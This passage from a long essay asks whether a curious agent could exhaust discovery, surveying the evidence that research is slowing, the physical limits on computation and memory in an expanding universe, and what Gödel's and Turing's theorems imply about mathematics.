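### What the laws leave open

Even a complete physics would leave much to do, for a reason the physicist Philip Anderson explained in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the universe from them.

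Anderson's examples include ammonia and sugar. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom flips back and forth through a triangle of hydrogen atoms about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule favours neither side. A sugar molecule made by a living thing is much larger, and it has a left-handed or right-handed shape that practically never flips into its mirror image. The laws that govern its atoms treat the two shapes alike, so a physicist who knew only those laws would have no reason to expect one rather than the other. Anderson thought that each new level of complexity, from molecules to cells to societies, needs its own concepts, and that finding them takes as much inspiration as finding the underlying laws did.

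A superintelligent agent could calculate far more from the laws than Anderson's colleagues could. But it would have to do the calculating, and much of what it learned would be new to it.

Horgan would reply that all this is detail. He reports that the biologist Thomas Eisner criticized him in 1996 for wrongly equating science with the search for great universal truths. Eisner's examples were the dance of honeybees and the echolocation of bats, which were worth discovering even though each is found in only one or a few species.

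Horgan treats a theory as more fundamental the more widely it applies in space and time, which also creates a problem. He counts evolution by natural selection among the greatest discoveries ever made, and he approvingly quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is the best idea anyone has had. Yet as far as we know, it applies only to life on one planet over the past 3.5 billion years. Horgan admits that biological theories are less fundamental than those of physics, but says that biology can mean more to us. If so, a theory's breadth is a poor guide to its importance. Someone who knew every law of physics in 1850 would still have had natural selection left to discover.

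The third premise is therefore the weakest. An end to fundamental physics seems quite possible, but that would not mean only trivia remained.

### Earlier announcements of the end

Critics of the argument often reply that scientists have made similar predictions before and been wrong. In 1894 Albert Michelson, who later won the Nobel Prize in physics, said that most of the grand underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established. He quoted a colleague's opinion that future discoveries lay in the sixth decimal place. Over the next eleven years physicists discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and proposed the first ideas of quantum theory and relativity. In 1980 Stephen Hawking suggested that physicists might have a complete theory by the end of the century, but they did not.

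These failed announcements are little evidence about whether science has an end. Announcements made too early would be wrong even if it does, and all of them would be wrong if it doesn't, so we should expect a long list of failures either way. The list does give us reason to distrust anyone's feeling that the end is near, since Michelson had that feeling two years before the discovery of radioactivity.

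Horgan also disputes the history, pointing out that physicists at the end of the nineteenth century were still arguing about whether atoms exist. He adds that modern science is only a few hundred years old, so its rapid progress may be a fluke rather than a permanent feature of the world. But such a short record is also a weak basis for predicting that science will end.

### Evidence that discovery is getting harder

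Measurements of a slowdown would be a better reason to expect an end. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of something useful, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working to raise it. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity in the American economy as a whole was halving about every 13 years.

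Part of this decline comes from measuring productivity by percentage growth. If plant breeders add two bushels a year to a field's yield, that is 4 percent growth when the field yields 50 bushels but only 1 percent when it yields 200. Their measured productivity falls to a quarter, although they add just as much grain as before. Ekerdt and Wu, whom Smith cites, offer another explanation. They argue that the rapid expansion of research drew in less able people and lowered researchers' average ability by between 37 and 53 percent.

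Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure discovery more directly in a 2023 study in *Nature*. It covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, according to The Economist. They used the CD index, which Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, explain as a way to tell work that breaks with the past from work that builds on it. Suppose that, in the five years after a paper appears,

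- a later papers cite it but none of its references,
- b cite both it and at least one of its references, and
- c cite its references but not the paper itself.

The score is (a − b)/(a + b + c), which runs from −1 to 1. With a = 6, b = 2 and c = 12, it is 4/20, or 0.2. A high score suggests that people stopped needing the older work. Average scores for papers fell by around 90 percent between 1945 and 2010.

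In August 2026, *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and four colleagues. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero and the paper scores 1. Old records are more likely to be missing their references, so old papers look more groundbreaking than they were. The critics checked 100 papers listed without references and found that 93 had some. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, said in a statement from their university, VUB, that almost all of the decline disappears when the errors are corrected. He added that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking.

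The original team had already answered an earlier version of the critique. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) found 48 of the 100 papers in the database they had used, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. They also criticised the data that Holst's team used. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, one in five works in that data is not research, including obituaries and children's books. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' adjustment, the average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is nearly the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

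Each side may be partly right. A fall of 0.082 is too large to be chance, but it is much smaller than the 0.36 the original study reported for the physical sciences. The comparison is rough because the 0.082 figure covers more fields and allows for changes in how people cite. Even so, missing references probably explain much of the original drop, and a smaller, real decline probably explains the rest. *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, October 2026) described the dispute as not yet fully resolved.

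Other evidence points towards some decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all three of the original researchers, collects 105 studies and finds that the large majority report one. Several don't use citations. One compares 4,114 car models, and another compares 11,000 images of Japanese woodblock prints. But in one of the listed studies, the share of papers with positive scores fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Journals may be publishing far more ordinary work alongside a steady number of breakthroughs. For patents, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) reports that the number of highly disruptive ones has risen since 1980.

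The index probably doesn't track importance either. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, deny that it measures innovation at all. The 1953 paper on the double helix scores 0.62, while a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which gave chemists a practical way to calculate the properties of molecules and helped win Kohn a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22. Horgan cites the 2023 study in support of his thesis, but he regards the double helix as one more detail within Darwin's framework, so by his standard even a highly disruptive paper need not be fundamental.

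### Why rising cost doesn't reveal a finite stock

Even if the decline is real and discoveries are taking more effort, that doesn't show that they will run out. People who look for the easiest discoveries first will find later ones harder whether the supply is finite or not. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, for example, but finding each new record prime takes more computing than the last.

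However, discoveries from a finite supply can become easier to make as the supply runs out. The last pieces of a jigsaw puzzle are the easiest to place because so few gaps remain. If fundamental physics were like a jigsaw, progress might speed up until nothing was left to discover.

Estimating how much remains to be discovered requires some knowledge of how much there is to discover in total. The resources needed for each discovery don't provide that on their own, though an agent with a fixed supply of resources can use them to work out how soon it will have to stop.

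### Whether AI has changed the trend

AI has already led to genuine breakthroughs in mathematics, although in February 2026 Horgan doubted that it would lead to any in science. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns transformations of space built from polynomials. It held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial transformation can always undo the first. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with AI. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that AI gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why".

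Smith argues that AI removes the main limit on research, the number of trained human brains. People take decades to reach the frontier of a field, but an AI can absorb the literature quickly, and anyone with enough chips can run more copies. Smith sees early signs of faster progress in medicine and other sciences, though he says it is far too soon to tell how much AI will raise productivity across the economy. He also acknowledges that AI may eventually face diminishing returns.

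The disruption studies can't settle the matter yet, partly because a score based on five years of citations won't exist for a 2026 paper until 2031. Wu and colleagues list one study in which research about AI became more disruptive after 2014 and another in which AI patents became less disruptive. Neither study measures how AI affects other sciences.

Adding researchers would not by itself reverse the decline in research productivity that Bloom and his colleagues found. If productivity kept halving every 13 years, a thousand times as many researchers could maintain the old rate of progress for about 130 years. AI might also make each researcher more productive, which would extend that period. But 130 years is very short compared with the trillions of years a civilisation could last.

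If fundamental physics can be finished, faster research would also finish it sooner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that AI will bring about "the discovery of all of physics", according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). He meant this as a promise, but if it came true, a successor that valued only the search for fundamental laws would have nothing left to look for.

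## How much a finite universe lets anyone compute and know

Even a successor that knew all the fundamental laws of physics would need memory, energy and time to work out what follows from them. Physicists have estimated how much of each the universe can supply. Several estimates depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If dark energy keeps its present strength forever, the supplies are enormous but finite.

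### How much a region can store

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on the entropy S of anything with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R:

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, ħ is the reduced Planck constant from quantum theory, and c is the speed of light. Dividing by k ln 2 gives the limit in bits. A kilogram of matter has an energy of Mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules. Within a radius of one metre, it can therefore store at most

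2π × 1 × (9 × 10^16) / (1.05 × 10^-34 × 3 × 10^8 × 0.693) ≈ 2.6 × 10^43 bits.

By the same formula, a single hydrogen atom could hold about 4 million bits, according to *Genesis*, which adds that the bound is probably at least 100 times too high. For ordinary matter and radiation, it is too high by a much larger factor. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd described a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop" that turns all its matter into computing machinery at about a billion degrees. It stores around 10^31 bits, whereas Bekenstein's bound would allow about 10^42 in a sphere of that mass and volume.

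Adding matter to a sphere of fixed size raises the limit on how much information it can store, until it collapses into a black hole. A sphere with a radius of one metre collapses at about 113 times the mass of the Earth, when the limit is 1.7 × 10^70 bits. Any further matter makes the black hole bigger, so the maximum information a region can store depends on its surface area rather than its volume.

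Physicists still argue about what exactly the bound covers. *The Bekenstein Bound* (Page, 2018) lists counterexamples for many definitions of radius, energy and entropy. For instance, light trapped between enough metal plates can exceed the bound by any factor, but only if one ignores the plates' energy. Horacio Casini has proved the bound for one careful set of definitions. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) warns against equating entropy with information, because entropy depends on how one describes a system. These objections make the exact figure uncertain, but they don't show how to build an unlimited memory.

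### What it costs to forget

A finite memory eventually fills up, and its owner has to erase something. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing has a minimum price. Before the erasure a bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states have become one, so the memory's entropy has fallen, and the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy to make up for it. At temperature T, this means releasing heat of at least

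Q = kT ln 2.

At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Modern computers use about a billion times more, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). The review also discusses objections, including that erasing a bit need not use energy. In principle, it could use angular momentum instead, by disturbing an orderly collection of spinning particles. But someone would still have to find or create that order.

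Calculation without erasure has no such minimum energy requirement. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković describe the standard method in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). A computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its memory returns to its initial state. Apart from loading the question and writing down the answer, this can use arbitrarily little energy. However, heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a stored bit, and correcting the error means erasing the record of what went wrong. Even a civilisation that used very little energy would therefore eventually run out.

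Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so Sandberg and colleagues suggested that a civilisation might do best to stay dormant until the universe is colder. The radiation left over from the big bang is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as space expands. The cosmological horizon also emits radiation, at about 2.7 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, the radiation from the big bang will be colder than that, and the surroundings will stop cooling. A joule would then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it does today.

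Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, disagree. The universe is still full of hot things next to cold ones, and a civilisation can use these, instead of the background radiation, to absorb its entropy. Each bit erased then uses up one bit of order, whatever the temperature of the background. Waiting would help only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter within reach and used up all these temperature differences. Until then it would do better to collect matter quickly, because stars are constantly wasting usable energy.

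### How many operations the universe allows

Energy also limits how fast a system can compute. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second. It must have this energy but need not use it up. Lloyd's laptop could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same limit to everything within sight. If ρ is the average density of matter and t is the age of the universe, light has had time to cross a distance of roughly ct. The matter in a region of that size has an energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Multiplying by t and dividing by ħ gives the greatest possible number of operations so far:

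ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120.

Lloyd estimated that the universe's matter and radiation could have used about 10^90 bits of memory for computation. All the world's computers together performed no more than about 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote.

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman estimate how much energy a civilisation could collect for future computing. They imagine it sending self-copying machines in every direction at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Because expansion carries distant matter away, nothing from beyond half the distance to the horizon would ever get back, so the civilisation can draw on only an eighth of the volume within the horizon. Expansion also stretches the returning radiation, which loses seven-eighths of its energy on average. The civilisation therefore receives 1/64 of the energy in matter within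 the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules based on measured quantities.

It cannot cool its computers below the horizon's temperature, T = ħH/2πk, without spending energy, where H is the rate of expansion. Dividing the energy by Landauer's price at that temperature gives the limit:

E/(kT ln 2) ≈ 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

If the machines computed where they were and sent back only their results, they could do about a sixth as much computation. Krauss and Starkman add that computing power cannot keep doubling at its familiar pace for more than about 600 years.

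The past and future limits are similar in size but measure different things. Lloyd counts every elementary step, while Krauss and Starkman count bits that each use the minimum amount of energy. A reversible computer could take many steps for each bit it erased, so Krauss and Starkman's limit restricts how often a civilisation can correct errors and free up memory, rather than every step of its thought.

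### What lies within the horizon

The largest of these numbers is the entropy of the cosmological horizon itself. For a horizon of area A it is

S = kc³A/4ħG,

where G is the constant in Newton's law of gravity. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, put the horizon 16.7 billion light years away and its entropy at 2.99 × 10^122 times k, which is about 4.3 × 10^122 bits. By contrast, all the radiation left over from the big bang in the observable universe has an entropy of only about 5 × 10^89 times k.

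Physicists usually take the horizon's entropy as a measure of how many states everything inside it could be in. This capacity can't be used as memory, because a region that reached that entropy would have no usable energy left for thinking. Krauss and Starkman's limit on how much information a civilisation could process is about 300 times smaller than the horizon's entropy.

The horizon also removes evidence. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, an earlier paper by Krauss and Starkman, calculates how soon distant galaxies will become undetectable. In about 150 billion years, expansion will have stretched the light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies by a factor of more than 5,000. After a little more than two trillion years, the factor will exceed 10^53, and even the most energetic rays will be undetectable because their wavelengths will be longer than the distance to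 the horizon. Astronomers who evolved after that could not discover the expansion of the universe by observing distant galaxies. A curious successor would have to record the sky while it could, because it could not later recover what it had missed.

### Dyson's plan for endless thought

A finite supply of energy need not mean a finite amount of thought. In *Time Without End* (1979), Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think forever on a limited supply. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than on any particular material, so that one could rebuild it in colder and colder bodies. According to his scaling law, a mind at temperature T uses power of at least

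kfQT²,

where Q is the entropy it produces in one moment of experience, about 10^23 bits for a human, and f is a constant that sets the speed of thought. At half the temperature a mind thinks half as fast and uses a quarter of the power. Each thought takes twice as long but costs half as much.

As a body cools, its ability to radiate heat falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat it produces, so eventually it can't shed heat fast enough. Dyson proposed that the civilisation think for a while, then hibernate while its waste heat drained away.

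A simple schedule shows how this could work. Suppose that each era lasts 32 times as long as the one before, and that in each new era the civilisation cuts both its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake to a quarter of their previous values. It thinks a quarter as fast, for a quarter of the time, over a period 32 times as long, so it has twice as many thoughts as in the previous era. It uses a sixteenth of the power while awake, so each era takes 32/64, or half, as much energy as the one before. Over infinitely many eras, the total energy used never exceeds twice that of the first era, but the number of thoughts grows without limit.

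Krauss and Starkman's main objection is that accelerating expansion sets a minimum temperature. If dark energy is constant, the civilisation can't get colder than the horizon without running a refrigerator, which uses energy. Every thought then requires some minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts. Dyson accepted that his plan fails if the acceleration continues, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013).

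At 10^23 bits a moment, 1.35 × 10^120 bits would still be enough for about 10^97 moments of human-like experience. Divided among ten billion people, that would give each person about 4 × 10^79 years of subjective experience. By Dyson's scaling law, though, a thought that now takes a second would take about 4 × 10^24 years at the horizon's temperature.

Krauss and Starkman think the hibernation plan would fail in any universe that expands forever, even without a minimum temperature. A sleeping civilisation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A very cold body also has trouble losing heat. A system of fixed size can radiate only by dropping from one energy level to a lower one, and eventually its thermal energy is smaller than the gap between levels.

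Their argument about memory matters more for discovery. A civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is limited to some number of bits, n. Once the memory is full, the civilisation has to erase something before it can learn anything else, and erasing uses energy. It could avoid this by reshuffling the same data forever, but then it could have at most 2^n different states of mind. So even if hibernation allowed infinitely many thoughts, a mind with a fixed memory could have only finitely many different ones.

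Dyson answered that life might be analogue rather than digital. His model was the intelligent dust cloud in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. Such a cloud could store information in the positions and movements of its grains and spread out as the universe expanded. The gaps between its energy levels would shrink as it grew, so it could keep losing heat. Krauss and Starkman had noted that increasing a system's size might avoid the cooling problem, but they thought this would create other difficulties.

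Being analogue would not by itself give the cloud an infinite memory, because Bekenstein's bound applies equally to analogue and digital storage. Growth might help, because the bound rises in proportion to the radius, so a cloud with a fixed amount of energy could in principle store more and more as it spread. But in a universe with constant dark energy, a cloud larger than the horizon would lose contact with its own edges, and its memory could not grow any further.

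### Thinking faster before a collapse

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler considered a universe that eventually stops expanding and collapses, heating up without limit. If it collapsed unevenly, some directions would become hotter than others, and a civilisation could draw energy from the difference. Tipler argued that the available energy would grow so quickly that minds could perform infinitely many operations in the finite time before the end, and would experience that time as an endless life.

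David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, defended the physics of this idea in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and later argued for unlimited computation on more general grounds. According to *Realism and infinity*, a blog post criticising him, Deutsch thinks infinite knowledge is possible whether the universe collapses or expands forever. The post objects that computation would have to stop once a collapsing universe shrank to about the Planck length (10^-35 metres), where current theories of space break down.

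The corresponding limit for time, the Planck time, is about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Suppose that a civilisation did the same amount of thinking each time its remaining time halved. Starting with one second left, the remaining time could halve only about 143 times before reaching the Planck time. Tipler's plan would work only if space and time remained usable at far smaller scales, which no established theory describes.

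Deutsch suggested in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people in a universe that keeps expanding might learn to harness dark energy. Krauss and Starkman argue that this is impossible if dark energy is constant. The horizon's radiation would warm a cold enough object, and one could draw energy from that, but cooling the object first would take more energy than one got back.

### Whether dark energy is fading

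Much of the case against endless thought assumes that dark energy is constant, but astronomers now have some evidence that it changes. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure the universe's past expansion. In March 2025 its team released results from nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars (very bright galactic cores). Together with other measurements, these suggested that dark energy is weakening. The strength of the combined signal was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars the team included, which is below the 5 that physicists usually want before they announce a discovery.

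Results since then are mixed on whether dark energy is changing. A catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars strengthened the case that it is (Lea, 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*). The final results of a separate 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard theory either (Quanta Magazine, 2026, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*). But another result from 2026 moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy (Space Daily, 2026, *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars*). The expansion of the universe is still speeding up (Lea, 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*). The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is very convinced that the universe may be expanding differently than expected (Schilling, 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). The same article calls an eventual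 collapse a remote possibility.

The evidence for change is serious but not conclusive. It also covers the past several billion years, which are a weak basis for predicting the next trillion.

If dark energy keeps weakening, the temperature floor may disappear. The horizon's temperature is proportional to the rate of expansion, so it would keep falling as long as that rate fell, even if the expansion was still accelerating. The most serious objection to Dyson's plan would then no longer apply. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* describes an argument by Katherine Freese and William Kinney that hibernation might work in models with other than the simplest kind of acceleration.

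If the acceleration eventually stopped, the horizon might disappear too. This is why Profumo and colleagues warn that their entropy figure depends on dark energy staying constant. Without a horizon, a civilisation could communicate over ever larger distances, which would help Dyson's growing cloud. Krauss and Starkman argue that the civilisation could still collect only a finite amount of energy, because the expansion limits how far any machine's gravity can reach and the background radiation thins out too quickly. But Dyson's proposal doesn't need infinite energy, and the harder problems would be maintaining the cloud and finding room for new memories.

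Dark energy might instead grow stronger. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) explains that the horizon would then shrink to nothing in a finite time. Krauss and Starkman calculate that this would greatly tighten the limit on future computation, and that a civilisation would do better to compute early, before the horizon warmed.

### Repetition and how long it takes

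Another argument for an end to novelty applies even if energy never runs out. Any closed machine with a fixed rule and a finite memory must eventually repeat itself, like a clock with twelve positions. A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible states, so after that many steps it must have been in some state twice. Since the same state always leads to the same next state, the machine then repeats the same sequence.

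This is only the latest possible time. The world of 300 switches, whose rule has no pattern, would probably start repeating after about 2 × 10^45 steps, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small crowd are likely to share a birthday. But its battery lasts only a million steps, so it would run down long before then.

The argument also requires the machine to be closed. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) points out that part of a larger system need not repeat within the time that an isolated system of the same size must, because its surroundings can keep disturbing it. A mind that observes the world is open in this sense. But the world and the mind together might form a closed system, which would have to repeat eventually if it had finitely many states.

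For the universe, the relevant closed system would be everything within the horizon. If its entropy of 2.99 × 10^122 counts its possible states, there are about 10^(1.3 × 10^122) of them, and the recurrence time is roughly that many seconds or years. The choice of unit hardly matters because it changes the exponent by only about 7. In quantum theory, the region would return only close to an earlier state, and a very close return could take far longer.

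| Event, if dark energy stays constant | Approximate years from now |
|---|---|
| The surroundings stop cooling | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| The last light from beyond the local supercluster becomes undetectable | 2 × 10^12 |
| The last ordinary stars burn out | 10^14 |
| Life with human energy needs runs out of fuel | more than 10^50 |
| The largest black holes evaporate | 10^100 |
| Everything within the horizon returns close to an earlier state | 10^(10^122) |

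Krauss and Starkman estimate that physical limits would end a civilisation after more than 10^50 to 10^100 years, if the decay of matter does not end it sooner. Even 10^100 years is a negligible fraction of the recurrence time. The universe would have no usable energy for almost all of that time, and any mind that appeared would form by chance from random motion and last only briefly.

The comparison comes out the same way for a very small machine. A machine with 400 bits of memory, enough to store fifty letters of ordinary text, has 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120, possible states. If it had to erase one bit at every step, it would use up Krauss and Starkman's entire energy supply before it had been in 53 percent of those states. A perfectly reversible machine could go further, but it would still need energy to correct its errors.

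A finite civilisation is therefore far more likely to run out of usable energy than to run out of possible states and have to repeat itself. It might still repeat itself out of habit or because its memory was small.

### What an agent cannot know about its own world

Even with unlimited energy, an agent could not learn everything about a universe that contained it. In a world of ten two-way switches, four of which make up an observer, the observer can be in 16 states and the world in 1,024. Each state of the observer is therefore compatible with an average of 64 states of the world, so the observer can't have a different record for each state of the world.

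Thomas Breuer, a philosopher of physics, proved more generally in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that no observer can tell apart all the present states of a system that contains it. An outside instrument might do so by ending up in a different state for each state of the system. But if two states of the system differ only in what lies outside an observer within it, the observer and all its records are the same in both. Breuer's proof doesn't rely on counting states, so it holds even for observers with infinitely many of them.

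Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a memory made from 10^43 kilograms of matter could hold at most about 10^69 bits. Lloyd estimates 10^90 bits for the matter and radiation in the observable universe, so such a memory could hold at most about one part in 10^21 of a complete description of them.

The agent could still know the laws, which take much less room than a list of everything they govern. It could also describe any part of the world that followed a simple enough pattern. If the six switches outside the observer always had the same setting, a single bit would describe them all.

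*Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), by the physicist David Wolpert, describes another limit, which no amount of memory, speed or information about the laws of physics would remove. Suppose a machine answers questions by turning a light on for yes and off for no. Someone asks it whether the light will be off when it answers. If the machine turns the light on, it has wrongly predicted that the light will be off. If it leaves the light off, it has wrongly predicted that the light will be on.

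Using a second machine solves only part of the problem. Wolpert proved that two machines cannot both always predict each other's answers correctly if people can choose each machine's question independently. For example, someone could ask the first machine whether the second will answer yes, and ask the second whether the first will answer no. The first is right only if the two answers match, and the second is right only if they differ, so at least one machine is wrong.

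There will therefore always be facts that a given agent cannot know, however simple its universe is. But the agent could still run out of things to find out, because exhaustion concerns only the questions it could answer. It could even understand exactly why the remaining facts were beyond its reach.

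## Whether mathematics is inexhaustible, and for whom

A successor that had learned every physical law it could test would still have mathematics. Studying prime numbers takes no telescope or particle accelerator, and the expansion of the universe can't put them out of reach. People who think mathematics has no end usually cite two theorems from the 1930s. Both are correct, but they are weaker evidence than one might suppose that mathematics would always occupy a curious agent, and a simpler fact supports that conclusion better.

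### What Gödel and Turing proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem. In its modern form:

For every consistent formal system that can derive the Peano axioms, the basic axioms of arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

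Gödel showed how to build such a statement for any system. In effect, it reads "this statement has no proof in the system". If it had a proof, the system could also prove that this proof exists, which would contradict the statement and make the system inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of the statement, so the statement is true. A mathematician can add it as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will have its own true statement that it cannot prove. Mathematics is inexhaustible in Gödel's sense because no list of axioms that a computer could generate would be complete.

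Alan Turing's theorem of 1936 is about methods rather than axioms. Some programs eventually halt and others run forever, and Turing proved that no single program can tell which will happen for every program and every input. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would halt exactly if it didn't halt, which is a contradiction. For much the same reason, Wolpert's machine could not predict whether its own light would be off.

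Many mathematical questions can be restated as halting questions. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that tests these numbers in turn and stops at the first exception will halt only if he was wrong. Mathematics is inexhaustible in Turing's sense because no single method can answer even all the halting questions. Any reliable method must fail on infinitely many of them, because adding a list of the missing answers would complete a method that failed on only finitely many.

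Neither theorem identifies a question that can never be answered. A statement that one system can neither prove nor disprove may have a short proof in a stronger one.

### Dyson's inference from mathematics to physics

Freeman Dyson thought that Gödel's theorem guaranteed endless physics as well. In May 2004 he reviewed a book by the physicist Brian Greene and recalled their debate at the 2001 World Economic Forum in Davos. The question was "When will we know it all?", and Greene had defended "soon" and Dyson "never". Letters that The New York Review of Books published that July set out Dyson's reasoning:

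1. For any finite set of rules for doing mathematics, there are statements that nobody can prove or disprove by those rules. Pure mathematics is therefore inexhaustible.
2. The laws of physics are a finite set of rules, and they include the rules for doing mathematics.
3. So physics is inexhaustible too.

Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford, agreed that science is inexhaustible but rejected this argument for it. A consistent formal system that contains both the laws of physics and arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. But the ones that Gödel's theorem supplies are about whole numbers, not physics, so Feferman thought the physical laws in the system could still be complete.

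The clock with twelve positions has only one law, which is that the hand moves forward one hour at each tick. Adding arithmetic to that law produces a system with undecidable statements about numbers, but there would still be nothing more to learn about how the clock works.

Feferman added that physicists rarely use the kind of arithmetic in which such gaps appear. All the mathematics they apply fits within Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics, and much weaker axioms are enough for scientific purposes.

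Dyson also argued in the same review that a quantum theory of gravity was pointless, because it is probably impossible to observe the single particles of gravity that it predicts. But *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility* (Fallis, 2004) points out that it is just as unclear how a physicist could test an undecidable statement about huge and complicated sets of numbers. Someone who wants physics to stick to what is observable can't count such statements as unfinished physics.

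Part of Dyson's conclusion survives if it is about predictions rather than laws. A machine could search for a contradiction in the formal system and ring a bell if it found one. If the system is consistent, the bell will never ring. But Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the system could contain every law of physics and still not settle whether the bell will ring. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf found a less contrived example. They proved that no general method can tell, from a description of how a material's particles interact, whether exciting the material takes some minimum amount of energy.

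However, one example requires a machine that runs forever, and the other requires an infinitely large material. In a finite universe the machine will wear out, and one could in principle find out whether its bell will ring by following its steps until then.

Dyson had quoted Greene as saying that only applied science would remain once physicists had the fundamental equations. Greene replied in a letter that he had never believed this. At Davos he had said that the search for the basic ingredients and laws of the universe might one day end, which would complete one "fantastically interesting but limited chapter". He had written in 1999 that a final theory would be a beginning rather than an end.

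Dyson had been working from memory and apologised to Greene for not checking. He also thanked Feferman for explaining why nobody needs Gödel's theorem to believe that science is inexhaustible, so he kept his conclusion but accepted a different argument for it.

### Theorems the agent could prove

Feferman's argument was much simpler. Whatever axioms mathematicians use, infinitely many theorems follow from them, and at any moment people have proved only finitely many. He thought experience showed that progress depends far more on using accepted principles ingeniously than on finding new ones.

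For a curious agent, this matters more than Gödel's theorem does. If the agent is a fixed computer program that gets no outside help, a computer could in principle list everything it would ever prove. Gödel's theorem then implies that, if the agent is consistent and can do arithmetic, there are truths of arithmetic it can never prove, however much memory and time it has. Those truths would not keep it from running out of mathematics to discover, because it could never establish them. It might guess a new axiom correctly, but it would have no reliable way of guessing right every time.

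The agent could keep busy with theorems that it is able to prove but hasn't yet. There are infinitely many of these, but that doesn't guarantee they would stay interesting, because 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on are also infinitely many theorems, and anyone who has learned to add would find them tedious.

For mathematics to be inexhaustible, there must also be no end to the theorems that need new ideas. Turing's proof that no single method can settle every halting question is some evidence of this. If such a method existed, an agent that had learned it would have nothing left to do except apply it. Since none exists, an agent that wants to answer more of these questions has to keep improving its methods.

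### The Busy Beaver numbers

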